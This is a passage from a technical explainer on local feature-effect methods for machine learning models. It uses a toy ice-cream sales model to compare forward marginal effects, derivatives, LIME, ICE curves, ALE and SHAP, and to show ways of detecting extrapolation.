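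Early software sometimes got such predictions wrong. When Williams added age squared to the model, an older command set age to 70 but left age squared at its sample average of 2,559, instead of 70², or 4,900. It returned a probability of 37%, when the correct answer was 10%. The *margins* command in the statistics program Stata avoids this error if the user declares that age squared is the square of age.

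The command also doesn't report a marginal effect for a product of two features because, as Williams explains, the product can't change unless one of the features does. The seller can ask about the effect of more sunshine or more events, but not about a change in 2·x1·x2 alone.

In 2007, Gelman and Pardoe, in *Average Predictive Comparisons for Models with Nonlinearity, Interactions, and Variance Components*, likewise defined effects for inputs instead of terms. Their predictive comparison for moving feature xj from a to b is

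[f(b, x−j) − f(a, x−j)] / (b − a),

where x−j stands for the other features. For day B, going from one hour of sunshine to two gives 3 boxes per hour, and going from one to three gives (9 − 1)/2 = 4 boxes per hour. The FME for the second move is the whole change, 8 boxes.

Gelman and Pardoe average over many changes of different lengths, so they divide by the step to put them on a common scale. But there is no distance between categories such as red and blue, so for these they set the denominator to 1. A combined change of one hour and one event has no obvious length either. The FME leaves out the division, so one definition covers all these cases.

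Feltham (2026), in *FormulaCompiler.jl and Margins.jl*, traces the spread of marginal effects from Stata to R and Python and adds Julia packages that run 622 times as fast on average as R's marginaleffects. Most of this software is designed for classical statistical models. Scholbeck and colleagues adapted the finite difference to machine learning so that it works with any prediction function, and Löwe and colleagues implemented it in fmeffects. The marginaleffects package can compute the same differences under another name.

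### The slope and the change

The derivative marginal effect (DME) and the forward marginal effect of feature xj at an observation x are

DME = limit of [f(xj + h, x−j) − f(x)] / h as h approaches 0

FME = f(xj + h, x−j) − f(x).

The DME is a rate, in boxes per hour, and the FME is a number of boxes. In the ice-cream model, the slope with respect to sunshine is 2·x1 + 2·x2. Expanding the square in the FME for h more hours gives

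(x1 + h)² + 2·(x1 + h)·x2 − x1² − 2·x1·x2 = h·(2·x1 + 2·x2) + h².

The first part is the slope times the step, so a prediction based on the slope alone is off by h² boxes, which is one box for a step of one hour.

| Day | Slope (boxes per hour) | FME of one more hour (boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 7 |
| D | 8 | 9 |

On day A, the slope for sunshine is zero, but another hour adds a box to the prediction. On day B, the slope works fairly well for another half hour, giving an increase of 1 box when the model predicts 1.25. For two more hours, it gives 4 boxes, half the actual change in the prediction. For events, the slope and the FME of one more event are both 2 on day B, because f is linear in x2 when sunshine is fixed.

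The formula for the slope contains no step, but people add a step, usually of one unit, when they interpret the slope. Feltham first describes marginal effects as the result of "a unit change" and in the next sentence defines them, for continuous features, as derivatives. These quantities differ unless the function is a straight line. The Stata manual gives a more careful interpretation, in which a slope of 0.5 means that the outcome would rise by 0.5 for one more unit if the rate stayed constant.

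The same caution applies to elasticities, which economists use to express slopes in percentages. The elasticity for sunshine on day B is the slope times x1/f, or 2·1/1 = 2. The model predicts that doubling the sunshine raises sales from one box to four, whereas applying the elasticity to a 100% increase in sunshine gives a 200% increase in sales, to three boxes.

In a logistic regression, the slope can understate or overstate the effect of a one-unit increase. The slope of the probability p with respect to feature j is θj·p·(1 − p), where θj is the feature's coefficient. If the coefficient is 1, the slope is 4.5 percentage points per unit at log-odds of both −3 and 3. But one more unit adds 7.2 points starting from −3 and 2.9 points starting from 3, because the curve gets steeper after −3 and flatter after 3. Gelman and Pardoe give an example in which one more unit raises a probability from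 about 0.1 to 0.3, although the slope at the starting point is about 0.1.

The slope is still a good summary for very small changes, and it doesn't require choosing a step. Software can approximate it without knowing the formula for f, by computing

[f(xj + h, x−j) − f(xj − h, x−j)] / 2h

for a tiny h. On day B, this gives exactly 2, because (1 + h)² − (1 − h)² = 4h. *NIMO* (2025) proposes a neural network designed so that its slopes at the average observation are the coefficients of a linear part. The paper warns that the slopes of other models may not be interpretable.

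### Why slopes fail for decision trees

The predictions of a decision tree are flat between jumps, because the tree sorts observations into groups and gives each group a single prediction.

Suppose the seller replaces the formula with a tree that has a single split, at 1.5 hours of sunshine. It predicts 0.5 boxes for duller days, the average of 0 and 1, and 11.5 for sunnier days, the average of 8 and 15. The slope is zero on all four days, just as it would be for a tree that didn't use sunshine. At the split itself, the slope is undefined. Software that estimated it there from two predictions 0.001 hours apart, one on either side of the split, would report 11/0.001 = 11,000 boxes per hour.

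A finite step can cross the jump. One more hour takes day B from 1 to 2 hours and raises the tree's prediction by 11 boxes. The FME is zero for the other three days because they don't cross the split. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that the spread of the FMEs can therefore indicate what share of the observations crossed a jump. They also recommend FMEs over derivatives for random forests and boosted trees, which combine many trees and so have more jumps, but are still flat between them.

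FMEs for trees can be very sensitive to the step. On day B, another 0.4 hours of sunshine leaves the prediction unchanged, while another 0.6 hours raises it by 11 boxes. Both numbers are correct for the tree, but the seller shouldn't conclude that the extra 0.2 hours would matter so much to customers. Dividing by the step to get a predictive comparison would not remove this sensitivity. Steps of 0.6, 1 and 2 hours all cross the same jump, but their predictive comparisons would be about 18, 11 and 5.5 boxes per hour.

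### Switching categories

A categorical feature, such as the type of day, has no slope and no natural step. The usual method in econometrics is to choose a reference category and compare every other category with it. For an observation x, a reference category r and another category c, the effect is

f(c, x−j) − f(r, x−j).

Williams describes the procedure for race in the diabetes model. For each person in the data, regardless of actual race, the analyst computes the predicted probability as if that person were white and then as if the same person were black, and takes the difference. In this sample, the differences ranged from 0.6 to 10.8 percentage points.

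Stata uses such differences automatically for features the user has declared categorical. If the user enters a 0/1 feature as an ordinary number, Stata computes a slope, as if values such as 0.5 were possible. According to the manual, most people prefer the difference because it is what someone would actually observe.

Scholbeck and colleagues instead start from the observation's own category:

FME = f(c, x−j) − f(x).

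Suppose the seller's model also included the type of day. With day B's weather, it predicts one box for a working day, three for a weekend day and six for a public holiday. Working days are the reference category, and the seller wants to know the effect of a holiday.

| Actual type of day | Effect with a fixed reference | FME of switching to a holiday |
|---|---|---|
| Working day | 6 − 1 = 5 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
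| Weekend | 6 − 1 = 5 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| Holiday | 6 − 1 = 5 | 6 − 6 = 0 |

With a fixed reference, the seller learns how holidays differ from working days in the same weather. The FME measures how the prediction would change if this particular day became a holiday. It suits questions about real cases. For example, Löwe and colleagues ask how much rain would have changed the predicted number of bike rentals on each dry day.

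Each FME is also the difference between two effects with a fixed reference. For the weekend day, the effect of a holiday is 5 and the effect of a weekend is 2, so the FME is 3. An analyst can therefore calculate either set of effects from the other, as long as the effects are available for individual observations and not only as averages.

### Two points on an ICE curve

An ICE curve contains every FME of its feature for that observation. At the observed value xij, the height of observation i's curve is f(xij, xi,−j), which is the observation's own prediction. At xij + h it is f(xij + h, xi,−j), the prediction after the step. Subtracting gives

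ICEi(xij + h) − ICEi(xij) = f(xij + h, xi,−j) − f(xi) = FME.

The proof uses only the definitions, so it holds for any model, including trees. The slope of day B's curve at one hour is its DME. If the seller plotted the FME for every possible step, the result would be day B's ICE curve, shifted to pass through zero at one hour.

An FME starts from the observed value, whereas the local changes in ALE run between the ends of an interval. Day C's local change of 5 boxes covers the hour before its observed value, and its FME for one more hour is 15 − 8 = 7 boxes.

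### Terms that cancel

An FME for sunshine doesn't include any part of the prediction that has nothing to do with sunshine. Scholbeck and colleagues call this property additive recovery, a term they take from Apley's work on ALE. To prove it, write the prediction function as a sum of three parts:

f(x) = g(xj) + I(xj, x−j) + r(x−j).

Here g depends only on the feature of interest, I contains its interactions with other features, and r contains everything that doesn't involve it. Any function can be written in this form, if necessary by letting some parts be zero. After a step h, the first two parts become g(xj + h) and I(xj + h, x−j), but r(x−j) is the same as before. In the difference between the predictions it cancels:

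FME = g(xj + h) − g(xj) + I(xj + h, x−j) − I(xj, x−j).

If the ice-cream model also predicted 20 more boxes for every event, whatever the weather, day C's prediction would rise from 8 to 28, but its FME for another hour of sunshine would still be 7. Of these 7 boxes, 5 come from the squared term (3² − 2²) and 2 from the interaction (2·3·1 − 2·2·1). Day B has no event, so its FME of 3 boxes comes entirely from the squared term.

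The interaction does not cancel, and it shouldn't, because the effect of sunshine depends on events. Scholbeck and colleagues show this with their function of x1 that is half straight line and half wave. When they added a second feature, x2, to this function, the FMEs for x1 did not depend on x2. When they multiplied the function by x2 instead, the FMEs varied with x2, although each one measured a change in x1 alone.

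Whether the other features cancel out of a marginal effect depends on the scale of the output. In a logistic regression without product terms, they cancel on the log-odds scale but not on the probability scale.

### How LIME fits a line near an observation

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, also describes how the prediction changes near one observation. Instead of comparing two predictions, it fits a simple model to many of them:

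1. Generate artificial observations by altering the feature values of the one to explain.
2. Compute the model's prediction for each of them.
3. Give each a weight that decreases with its distance from the original observation.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted predictions, usually with a penalty that limits the number of features it uses.

The linear model g is the one that minimises

Σ πi·[f(zi) − g(zi)]² + penalty,

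where zi is an artificial observation and πi its weight. LIME's explanation consists of the coefficients of g. Like the DME they are rates of change, but they describe a neighbourhood instead of a single point. This has some advantages. One fit covers all the features, and near a jump in a tree the line has a slope above or below zero where the DME would usually be zero.

The kernel width controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. For example, the ice-cream model predicts 0, 1, 4 and 9 boxes for artificial days with no event and 0, 1, 2 and 3 hours of sunshine. With a narrow kernel centred on day B, the day with three hours has almost no weight, and the days with zero and two hours have equal weights. The best line then has a slope of 2, the same as the DME. With a very wide kernel, all four days count equally and the slope is 3. This matches day B's FME only by coincidence, because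 day A would get the same line even though one more hour adds only one box to its prediction.

In practice, nobody knows in advance which kernel width is right. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives LIME's default as 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, which does not depend on how curved the model is. *Green LIME* (2025) explains that a highly nonlinear model needs a narrow kernel, but that a sensible width is difficult or even impossible to choose if the model's shape is unknown. *Regional Explanations* (2026) applied LIME to data on 1,000 German borrowers with 20 features and found that a slight change in the width could change the coefficients a lot.

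The slope of LIME's line can even have the wrong sign. Scholbeck and colleagues reproduce an example from Molnar's book with a single feature and a wavy prediction function. At x = 1.6 the prediction is 8.5 and falls as x increases, but with kernel widths of 0.75 and 2, LIME's line is flat or rising. A user could spot this mistake by plotting the function, but couldn't make such a plot with 20 features.

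LIME's results also vary because it draws its artificial observations at random, so two runs on the same observation can give different coefficients. *Green LIME* calls this instability the most frequent criticism of the method. Fixing the random numbers makes a result reproducible, but it doesn't make that draw any better than another. An FME involves no sampling, so repeating the calculation gives the same result.

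Several LIME variants are meant to fix these weaknesses. OptiLIME, one of many variants in the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), chooses the kernel width automatically by balancing the stability of the explanation against how closely the line follows the model. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* replaces the straight line with a flexible curve and samples only within a small ball around the observation. Its explanations followed the models more closely than LIME's and varied less, but a curve does not give the user one coefficient per feature.

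Checking how well the line fits is not enough to detect a bad explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) computed thousands of LIME explanations and found that, under some conditions, the coefficients changed while R², the usual measure of fit, stayed almost constant. Scholbeck and colleagues add that R² measures the fit to artificial observations, which are uncertain. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* recommends relying on the simple model only when its approximation is accurate enough, but a high R² doesn't show that it is.

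### The step is also a choice

Like LIME, which depends on the kernel width, the FME also depends on a choice, the size of the step. Day B's FME is 1.25 boxes for a step of half an hour, 3 for one hour and 8 for two. Scholbeck and colleagues accept that the step strongly affects the result, but argue that its meaning is much clearer than that of a kernel width. A doctor knows what it means for a patient to be five years older, but a kernel width of 0.75 doesn't describe anything about the patient.

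This reply is convincing when the question already specifies a step. Two sellers who use steps of one hour and two hours are asking different questions and both get correct answers, whereas users who try different kernel widths are usually asking the same question and get conflicting answers. If someone only wants to know how the model behaves near day B, the step is also a technical choice, and the FME has less of an advantage.

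### What an FME leaves out

An FME uses only two points on the ICE curve. For a day without an event, another model might predict one box if there are fewer than 1.9 hours of sunshine and four boxes otherwise. For another hour of sun on day B, its FME is 3, the same as in the ice-cream model. But for another half hour, the ice-cream model predicts 1.25 more boxes, while the other model predicts no increase. A seller who halved the FME would expect 1.5 more boxes, which is wrong for both models. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore supplement the FME with a measure of how closely the prediction follows a straight line along the step.

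The FME also doesn't show what happens beyond the step or in the other direction. If day B had an hour less sunshine, its predicted sales would fall by one box, not three.

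## Choosing the step and checking the result

An FME is exact for the step used to compute it, but that step may not suit the question. The seller may also want to scale the effect down to a smaller change, or may have chosen a step that ends where the model has no data.

### Ways to choose a step

The question often determines the step. If tomorrow is forecast to have one more hour of sunshine than today, the step is one hour. When the question is vaguer, Scholbeck and colleagues suggest a natural unit, such as one kilogram of body weight instead of one gram. One kilogram may make little difference to a patient, so a doctor might prefer a step of five. A patient can also lose five kilograms, so the doctor can recommend it if the model predicts a lower risk after that step.

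One unit of the feature, as recorded in the data, is a reasonable fallback for the step. The function in fmeffects that summarises a whole model uses a step of 1 by default, or 0.01 for features with a small range. This default is sensible only if the unit is. If the training data record weight in grams, a step of 1 is one gram, and the doctor has to enter 1,000 to see the effect of a one-kilogram change.

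If a feature has no meaningful unit, the analyst can base the step on how much the feature varies in the data, for instance one standard deviation. This makes features with different units easier to compare, because each one changes by an amount typical for it. A share of the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, also scales the step to the feature's variation and is less sensitive to a few extreme observations. Scholbeck and colleagues used steps of 20% of this range to explore joint changes in the pH and alcohol content of a wine.

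These steps can be hard to interpret. Over the seller's four days, the standard deviation of events is about 0.58, but no day can have 0.58 more events. The standard deviation of sunshine is about 1.3 hours, which is a possible change in the weather. The step also depends on the data set, so two shops that use the same model would get different effects for the same day if their past weather differed.

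Software may also use the same name for a different comparison. R Documentation's *comparisons {marginaleffects}* lists options for one or two standard deviations, the interquartile range and the distance from the smallest to the largest value. Its option for one standard deviation compares two values centred on the feature's mean, wherever the observation lies. For day B, it goes from about 0.85 to 2.15 hours of sunshine, which adds 3.9 boxes. A step of the same length starting from day B's actual value of one hour adds 4.2 boxes.

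### Why half the step need not give half the effect

An FME gives the total change in a model's prediction over a step, but doesn't show how the prediction changes within that step. Scholbeck and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a patient's diabetes risk will be 5 percentage points higher in ten years. The increase after five years need not be 2.5 points, because the predicted risk could stay flat for eight years and then jump.

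In the ice-cream model, the FME for sunshine is the slope times the step, plus the square of the step. Halving the step halves the first term but quarters the second, so an extra half hour of sunshine on day B adds a quarter of a box less than half of what an extra hour adds.

### The non-linearity measure

The non-linearity measure (NLM) scores how closely the prediction follows a straight line between the two ends of the step. Let f(t) be the prediction when the observation has completed a fraction t of the step, so that t runs from 0 to 1. The straight line is

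s(t) = f(0) + t·FME,

and m is the mean of f(t) along the path. (This is a different mean from the average prediction for the data, which SHAP uses.) The definition is

NLM = 1 − ∫ [f(t) − s(t)]² dt / ∫ [f(t) − m]² dt,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The upper integral measures the squared distance of the prediction from the straight line, and the lower one its squared distance from the mean. Scholbeck and colleagues also multiply both integrals by the length of the step, which cancels.

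For one more hour of sunshine on day B, the calculation is:

1. The prediction along the path is f(t) = (1 + t)², which rises from 1 to 4.
2. The straight line is s(t) = 1 + 3t. The difference is t² − t, and the integral of its square is 1/30, or 0.0333.
3. The mean prediction along the path is 7/3. The integral of the squared distance from it is 0.7556.
4. The NLM is 1 − 0.0333/0.7556, or about 0.96.

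The NLM is constructed like R², with the straight line as the fitted model. Scholbeck and colleagues considered using only the distance from the line, but that distance depends on the scale of the predictions. If the seller counted single ice creams instead of boxes, the distance would grow, but the NLM would stay at 0.96.

An NLM of 1 means the prediction follows the line exactly, so half the step gives half the effect. At 0, the line describes the predictions along the path no better than their mean does. Below 0, it does worse, and the NLM has no lower limit. Scholbeck and colleagues treat 0 as a firm boundary for non-linearity and let users decide whether to set a stricter one between 0 and 1.

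The NLM distinguishes the ice-cream model from the one that jumps from one box to four at 1.9 hours of sunshine. Both have an FME of 3 for another hour on day B. For the second model, the prediction stays at one box for nine tenths of the step while the line climbs steadily, so the NLM is about −1.7.

Negative values also arise where a prediction changes direction. In one simulation, Scholbeck and colleagues trained a support vector machine on 1,000 observations whose outcome included the term 20·(x3 − 0.5)². With a step of 0.1, the NLM indicated strong linearity where x3 was small or large and non-linearity around the turning point at 0.5. For the true function, the outcome falls and then rises by the same amount over a step from 0.45 to 0.55, so the effect is zero and the NLM is −5.

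A high NLM doesn't guarantee a small absolute error. On each of the seller's four days, halving the effect of one more hour overstates the effect of half an hour by a quarter of a box. But the NLM is only 0.63 on day A and above 0.99 on days C and D. The quarter of a box is a larger share of the whole effect on day A, where that effect is one box, than on day D, where it is nine.

If a step in a tree-based model crosses no jump, the prediction is constant and both integrals are zero, so the NLM is undefined even though the line fits perfectly. If the step crosses a single jump exactly halfway along its length, the NLM is 0.67, which looks fairly linear, but any shorter step has either no effect or the full effect.

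### Ranges of near-linear steps

The analyst can also compute the NLM for many steps and keep those with an NLM above a threshold. Scholbeck and colleagues call the result a local linear trust region. They try positive and negative steps and discard those with an NLM below 0.9. For one white wine with 10.7% alcohol, this gave a range of changes in alcohol content over which the predicted score was nearly linear.

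For day B, with a threshold of 0.9, the formula gives a range from about 0.67 hours less sunshine to about 2.03 hours more. The range extends further up than down because the curve is flattest near zero hours, where its bend is large compared with its rise.

Scholbeck and colleagues admit that the threshold is "debatable" and describe 0.9 as very high, chosen to leave a margin of safety. The ice-cream model suggests that the margin is thin. A step of two hours on day B has an NLM just above 0.90 and an effect of 8 boxes. Half of that is 4, but the model predicts only 3 more boxes for one hour, so a seller who trusted the threshold would overstate the effect by a third. The length of the range is also sensitive to the threshold:

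| Threshold | Longest increase in sunshine on day B |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.1 hours |
| 0.90 | 2.0 hours |
| 0.80 | 5.1 hours |

It is safer to decide how large an error must be to matter, then check the prediction at a few points along the step. The NLM is more useful for sorting through many observations, or for changes in several features at once, where nobody can inspect every path.

### The sine-wave simulation

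Scholbeck and colleagues tested the NLM on a function whose shape they knew, the half-straight, half-wavy one that they also used to show how effects depend on the model. It has a single feature, spread evenly between −5 and 5:

f(x) = x where x is negative,
f(x) = 5·sin(2x) where x is zero or positive.

They computed the FME and NLM of a two-unit step for every observation. At x = −3, the effect is 2 and the function is linear over the step, so a one-unit step has an effect of 1. At x = 1, the function falls from 4.5 to −1.4, an effect of −5.9. But it is even lower at x = 2, so the first unit alone has an effect of −8.3. The NLM for this step is about −0.6, which indicates that halving the two-unit effect would not give a reliable estimate of the one-unit effect.

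Scholbeck and colleagues repeated the calculation for the support vector machine trained on noisy data from this function. This time the NLM was lower in the straight half too, because the model had learned some of the noise. They removed all observations above x = 3, because adding two units to x would have moved them beyond the training data.

### When a step leaves the data

An FME that relies on extrapolation is still exact for the model, but it may say little about the process that produced the data.

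Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest on observations of one feature, x, between −5 and 5, with x² plus noise as the outcome. For each observation, they computed the effect of increasing x by one. For the true function, this effect is 2x + 1. The forest's effects followed a regular pattern for starting points up to 4, then became irregular because the step ended above 5, where the model had no training data.

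The break occurs because a tree puts every value above its last split into the same group, so the forest predicts the same outcome at 5.5 as at 5. A step from 4.5 to 5.5 should add 10, but the forest adds only about half of that, and from 5 to 6 it adds nothing. freerangestats.info's *Extrapolation is tough for trees!* (2016) shows the same weakness in random forests and boosted trees.

Other models extrapolate differently, which is itself a reason for caution. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, show a straight line and a parabola that fit the same data about equally well and then move far apart outside it. For two models that agree at the centre of the data, they prove that

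difference between the predictions ≤ (L1 + L2)·distance from the centre,

where L1 and L2 are the steepest slopes of the two models. The further a point is from the data, the more the answer can depend on which model the analyst happened to choose. Choosing more carefully doesn't help, because there is no evidence at that point with which to compare the models. The proof requires slopes with a finite limit, so it doesn't cover trees, whose predictions jump.

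### Four ways to detect extrapolation

The simplest check is whether each feature stays within its observed range. Löwe and colleagues built this check into fmeffects. In their bike-rental data, raising the temperature by 5 °C took 48 of the 731 days out of range, while lowering humidity by 10 percentage points took out only one. In the seller's data, adding an hour of sunshine takes only day D out of range, by raising it to four hours.

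The range check tests each feature separately, so it misses unusual combinations. For example, three hours of sunshine and no event, (3, 0), is within both ranges, but every sunny day in the data had an event. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations in which two features were never both positive. A random forest trained on them still made predictions in that empty quadrant, where its ICE curves rose roughly in proportion to x1². A range check would have passed all of these predictions. It also passes every switch between categories that occur in the data, such as changing a hot, dry day into a rainy one.

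A stricter check is whether a point lies inside the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the observations. With two features, the hull is the polygon formed by stretching a rubber band around the observations. A point lies inside if it is a weighted average of observations, with weights that are at least zero and add up to one. King and Zeng search for such weights with linear programming, which takes seconds even with many features and doesn't require constructing the hull.

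The check rejects (3, 0) because an average of zero events requires putting all the weight on days A and B, and neither had more than one hour of sunshine. It rejects (2, 0), the point day B reaches with an extra hour of sunshine, for the same reason. With a flexible model trained on these four days, the estimated effect of 3 boxes would have been a guess.

King and Zeng applied the hull to a standard question in political science, the effect of democracy. A hypothetical autocratic Poland in 1990 lies inside the hull of their data, but a hypothetical autocratic Canada in 1996 lies outside it, because no autocracy resembled Canada in other respects. When they switched all 5,814 country-years between autocracy and full democracy, only 28.4% of the altered cases fell inside the hull.

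The convex hull can also be too lenient. It includes the empty space in the middle of a ring of observations and the seller's average day, which has half an event. With many features, the hull becomes too strict because new observations nearly always fall outside it, as *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) argues.

Measures of local density avoid both problems by counting nearby observations. King and Zeng measure the distance between two points by dividing the difference in each feature by that feature's range and averaging the results. The nearest observed day to (3, 0) is B, at a distance of 0.33. B is also the nearest to (2, 0), at a distance of 0.17, so the shorter step ends closer to the data. Almost no country-years were within 0.1 of Saudi Arabia as a democracy in 1996, while about a quarter of the data were that close to Hungary as a democracy in 1989.

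*Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes a density estimate based on a point's nearest neighbours in the training data. Models trained on different parts of the data tended to disagree where this density was low, which supports using low density as a warning. The analyst still has to choose a cut-off and decide how to weight the features.

A random forest can measure how close two points are by the share of trees that put them in the same final group. This measure would fail in the parabola simulation, where every tree puts x = 6 in the same group as x = 5, so the two count as identical. A check that doesn't rely on the trained model is therefore preferable.

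Hooker's *Diagnosing extrapolation* (2004) turns the question into a classification problem. Is a point more likely to come from the data or from a uniform distribution, which spreads points evenly over the whole space? The risk score is

R(x) = U(x) / (U(x) + P(x)),

where U is the density of the uniform distribution and P that of the data. A score above 0.5 indicates extrapolation. Nobody knows P, but the analyst can mix the training data with artificial uniform points and train a classifier to tell them apart. Its predicted probability that a point is artificial then estimates R.

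*Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS* (2019) points out that the number of artificial points required grows exponentially with the number of features. Hooker's classification tree avoids generating these points by calculating the expected number in any box-shaped region from the region's volume. With 1,000 observations and 1,000 imaginary points spread uniformly, a region that takes up a tenth of the space should contain 100 imaginary points. If it contains only five observations, its score is 100/105, or about 0.95. The tree's splits also show which combinations of feature values to avoid.

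The score depends on how far the uniform distribution extends. Widening the distribution lowers U everywhere, so the same point looks safer. Scholbeck and colleagues suggest using the observed ranges or asking someone who knows the subject. The method can also flag training observations in sparse regions, which they consider correct because predictions there deserve caution too.

When a step fails a check, the analyst can shorten it or leave out the observation, but leaving out observations changes the group that any average describes. Scholbeck and colleagues suggest shortening the step until it ends within the data. The effect is then more reliable but describes a smaller change. If the starting point itself is an extrapolation, no step size can help, and they recommend leaving the observation out.

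### Short steps and full ICE curves

According to Löwe and colleagues, one advantage of FMEs over ICE curves is that FMEs extrapolate less, because a short step stays near the observation while a curve covers the feature's whole range. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) similarly compares ALE with methods that substitute values freely.

In the seller's data, half of the 16 predictions behind the ICE curves for sunshine are for pairs that never occurred. Adding one hour to each of the four days takes eight predictions, and only two of them, for (2, 0) and (4, 1), are for such pairs. The pair (4, 1) is also outside the observed range of sunshine, which can't happen with an ICE curve whose grid stops at the largest observed value. Short steps therefore reduce extrapolation but still need to be checked, as the 48 days in the bike-rental data show.

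The FME's advantage also depends on how someone reads the ICE curve. The doubtful parts of the curve don't affect the rest of it, so a seller who looks only at the part next to the observed value relies on the same two predictions as the FME. A PD curve averages the doubtful predictions with the others, so the seller can't avoid them in this way. The FME loses its advantage when the step is long. For example, adding three hours of sunshine to day A moves it to (3, 0), where that day's ICE curve ends.

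## Changing several features at once

Suppose day B had a second hour of sunshine and an event. The model predicts one box for (1, 0) and eight for (2, 1), so the FME of this joint step is 7 boxes. Computing it takes two predictions, and would still take two if ten features changed. The other methods return surfaces, leftover interactions or shares of a gap, and most of them become hard to use beyond two features. However, the FME doesn't show how much of the increase comes from the sun, from the event, or from having both on the same day.

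### Splitting the joint change

For a set S of features that change by steps hS while the others keep their values, the definition is

FME = f(xS + hS, x−S) − f(x).

Scholbeck and colleagues let the set include both numerical and categorical features, so the seller could ask about one more hour of sunshine on a day that also becomes a public holiday. They prove that the parts of the prediction that involve none of the changed features cancel, as they do for a single feature. Interactions among the changed features, or between them and the other features, remain.

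Sensitivity analysis, the study of how the output of a calculation responds to its inputs, has a standard way to break such a change down. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, start with main effects. A feature's main effect is the change in the prediction when that feature alone takes its step. The interaction of two features is whatever their main effects leave unexplained:

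- Sunshine alone: f(2, 0) − f(1, 0) = 4 − 1 = 3
- Event alone: f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) = 3 − 1 = 2
- Both: f(2, 1) − f(1, 0) = 8 − 1 = 7
- Interaction: 7 − 3 − 2 = 2

The interaction comes from the term 2·x1·x2, because an extra hour of sun adds two more boxes when there is an event than when there isn't. Three features give three main effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction. In general, k features give 2^k − 1 terms, which add up exactly to the FME. For ten features, that is 1,023 terms.

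The clinician who asked about blood pressure and cholesterol knows that raising blood pressure alone adds 3 percentage points to the prediction and raising both adds 4.1. To find the interaction, the clinician also needs the prediction with only cholesterol raised. If that alone added 0.8 points, the interaction would be 4.1 − 3 − 0.8 = 0.3 points.

Borgonovo and colleagues also define a feature's total effect, which is its main effect plus every interaction it takes part in. The total effect is 5 boxes for sunshine and 4 for the event. Each is the amount that would be lost if that feature stayed fixed while the other changed. The two add up to 9, not 7, because both include the interaction.

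### Surfaces instead of curves

When two features vary, an ICE curve becomes a surface, usually drawn as a heat map. The seller's model has only two features, so all four days share the same surface, which is the prediction function. The PD surface is identical because there are no other features to average over. Its height is 1 at (1, 0) and 8 at (2, 1), and the difference is the FME.

In larger models, every observation has its own ICE surface. Löwe and colleagues note that comparing many observations' heat maps by eye is difficult, and their bike-rental data would require 731 of them. A PD heat map averages these into one. Theirs shows that the forest predicts more rentals for warm days with low to medium humidity, but not which combinations of temperature and humidity occurred or how the prediction would change for a particular day. They instead plot each day by temperature and humidity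 and colour it by its FME for a chosen joint step. This plot shows many local effects at once, but only for one step, while a heat map covers every combination on its grid.

Herbinger, Wright and colleagues note that visual methods for feature effects are usually limited to two features. The number of predictions also grows quickly as features are added. With 20 grid values per feature, an ICE surface takes 400 predictions per observation for two features and 8,000 for three. The analyst can fix the third feature at a few values and draw a heat map for each, but then has to compare colours across plots to see the effect of changing all three features at once.

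### What second-order ALE leaves out

The ALE plot for a pair of features shows only their interaction, though it is easy to mistake for a surface of predictions. The method divides the plane into rectangles and measures how much the effect of one feature changes across each rectangle as the other feature rises. It then adds up these local interactions and removes the main effects of both features, which their individual ALE curves already show.

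For the move from (1, 0) to (2, 1), with each day placed at its own feature values, ALE gives:

| Part | Change (boxes) |
|---|---|
| ALE curve for sunshine | +5 |
| ALE curve for events | +3 |
| Second-order ALE | −1 |
| Sum | +7 |

The second-order plot falls by one box in this step, although the interaction adds two, because the curves already contain too much of the interaction. The sunshine curve rises by five boxes because it uses only day C, but sunshine adds only three to day B. The curve for events rises by three, but an event adds only two to day B. Together, the curves count three boxes of interaction instead of two, so the second-order plot subtracts one.

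The seller therefore has to add all three parts. In this model the sum is exact because there are no other features. In a larger model, the sum would combine averages over different observations and might not match the change for any one of them. Apley doesn't expect plots for three or more features to become common, since such interactions are hard to interpret and usually weaker. Without a three-feature plot, the sum of ALE parts for three features misses any three-way interaction.

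### SHAP interaction values

SHAP can report interactions too, but as parts of a gap. According to Borgonovo and colleagues, the usual version for tree-based models is an index from game theory called the Shapley-Owen value. For two features, it is

v(both) − v(sunshine) − v(events) + v(none),

where v is the average prediction when those features are known. With all four days as background data, day B's interaction value is 1 − 2 − 3.5 + 6 = 1.5. Learning only about the sunshine lowers the expected prediction by 4 boxes, and learning only that there is no event lowers it by 2.5. That makes 6.5, but day B is only 5 boxes below average, and the interaction value of 1.5 accounts for the difference. The ordinary SHAP values of −3.25 and −1.75 give half of it to each feature.

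At (2, 1), the interaction value is 8 − 6 − 6.5 + 6 = 1.5, the same as before. A seller who looked at how this value changes would conclude that the interaction contributes nothing to the step, when it contributes two of the seven boxes. The results differ because a SHAP interaction value compares one day with the background data, while the interaction in a joint step compares a day with its altered version.

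The index is also defined for larger groups, but ten features already have 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. A formula in Borgonovo and colleagues' paper shows that the value for a pair includes half of every three-way interaction involving that pair, as well as the pair's own effect.

Day B's ordinary SHAP values add up to −5, so they can't divide up the 7 boxes. They would also be the same whatever step the seller had in mind. It works better to subtract them from the SHAP values at (2, 1), which are 0.75 for sunshine and 1.25 for events. The differences are 4 for sunshine and 3 for events, and they add up to 7 because the average prediction cancels.

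But this division still depends on the background data. If the seller used only the two days without an event as background, the differences would be 4.5 and 2.5. The seller asked about day B with and without the changes, so no other day should affect the answer.

### The starting day as the only reference

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) studies the version of SHAP that replaces the background data with a single reference observation. Features that are still unknown take their values from that observation.

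To explain the joint step, the seller uses day B as the reference and (2, 1) as the observation:

| Order of changes | Sunshine adds | Event adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sunshine first | 4 − 1 = 3 | 8 − 4 = 4 |
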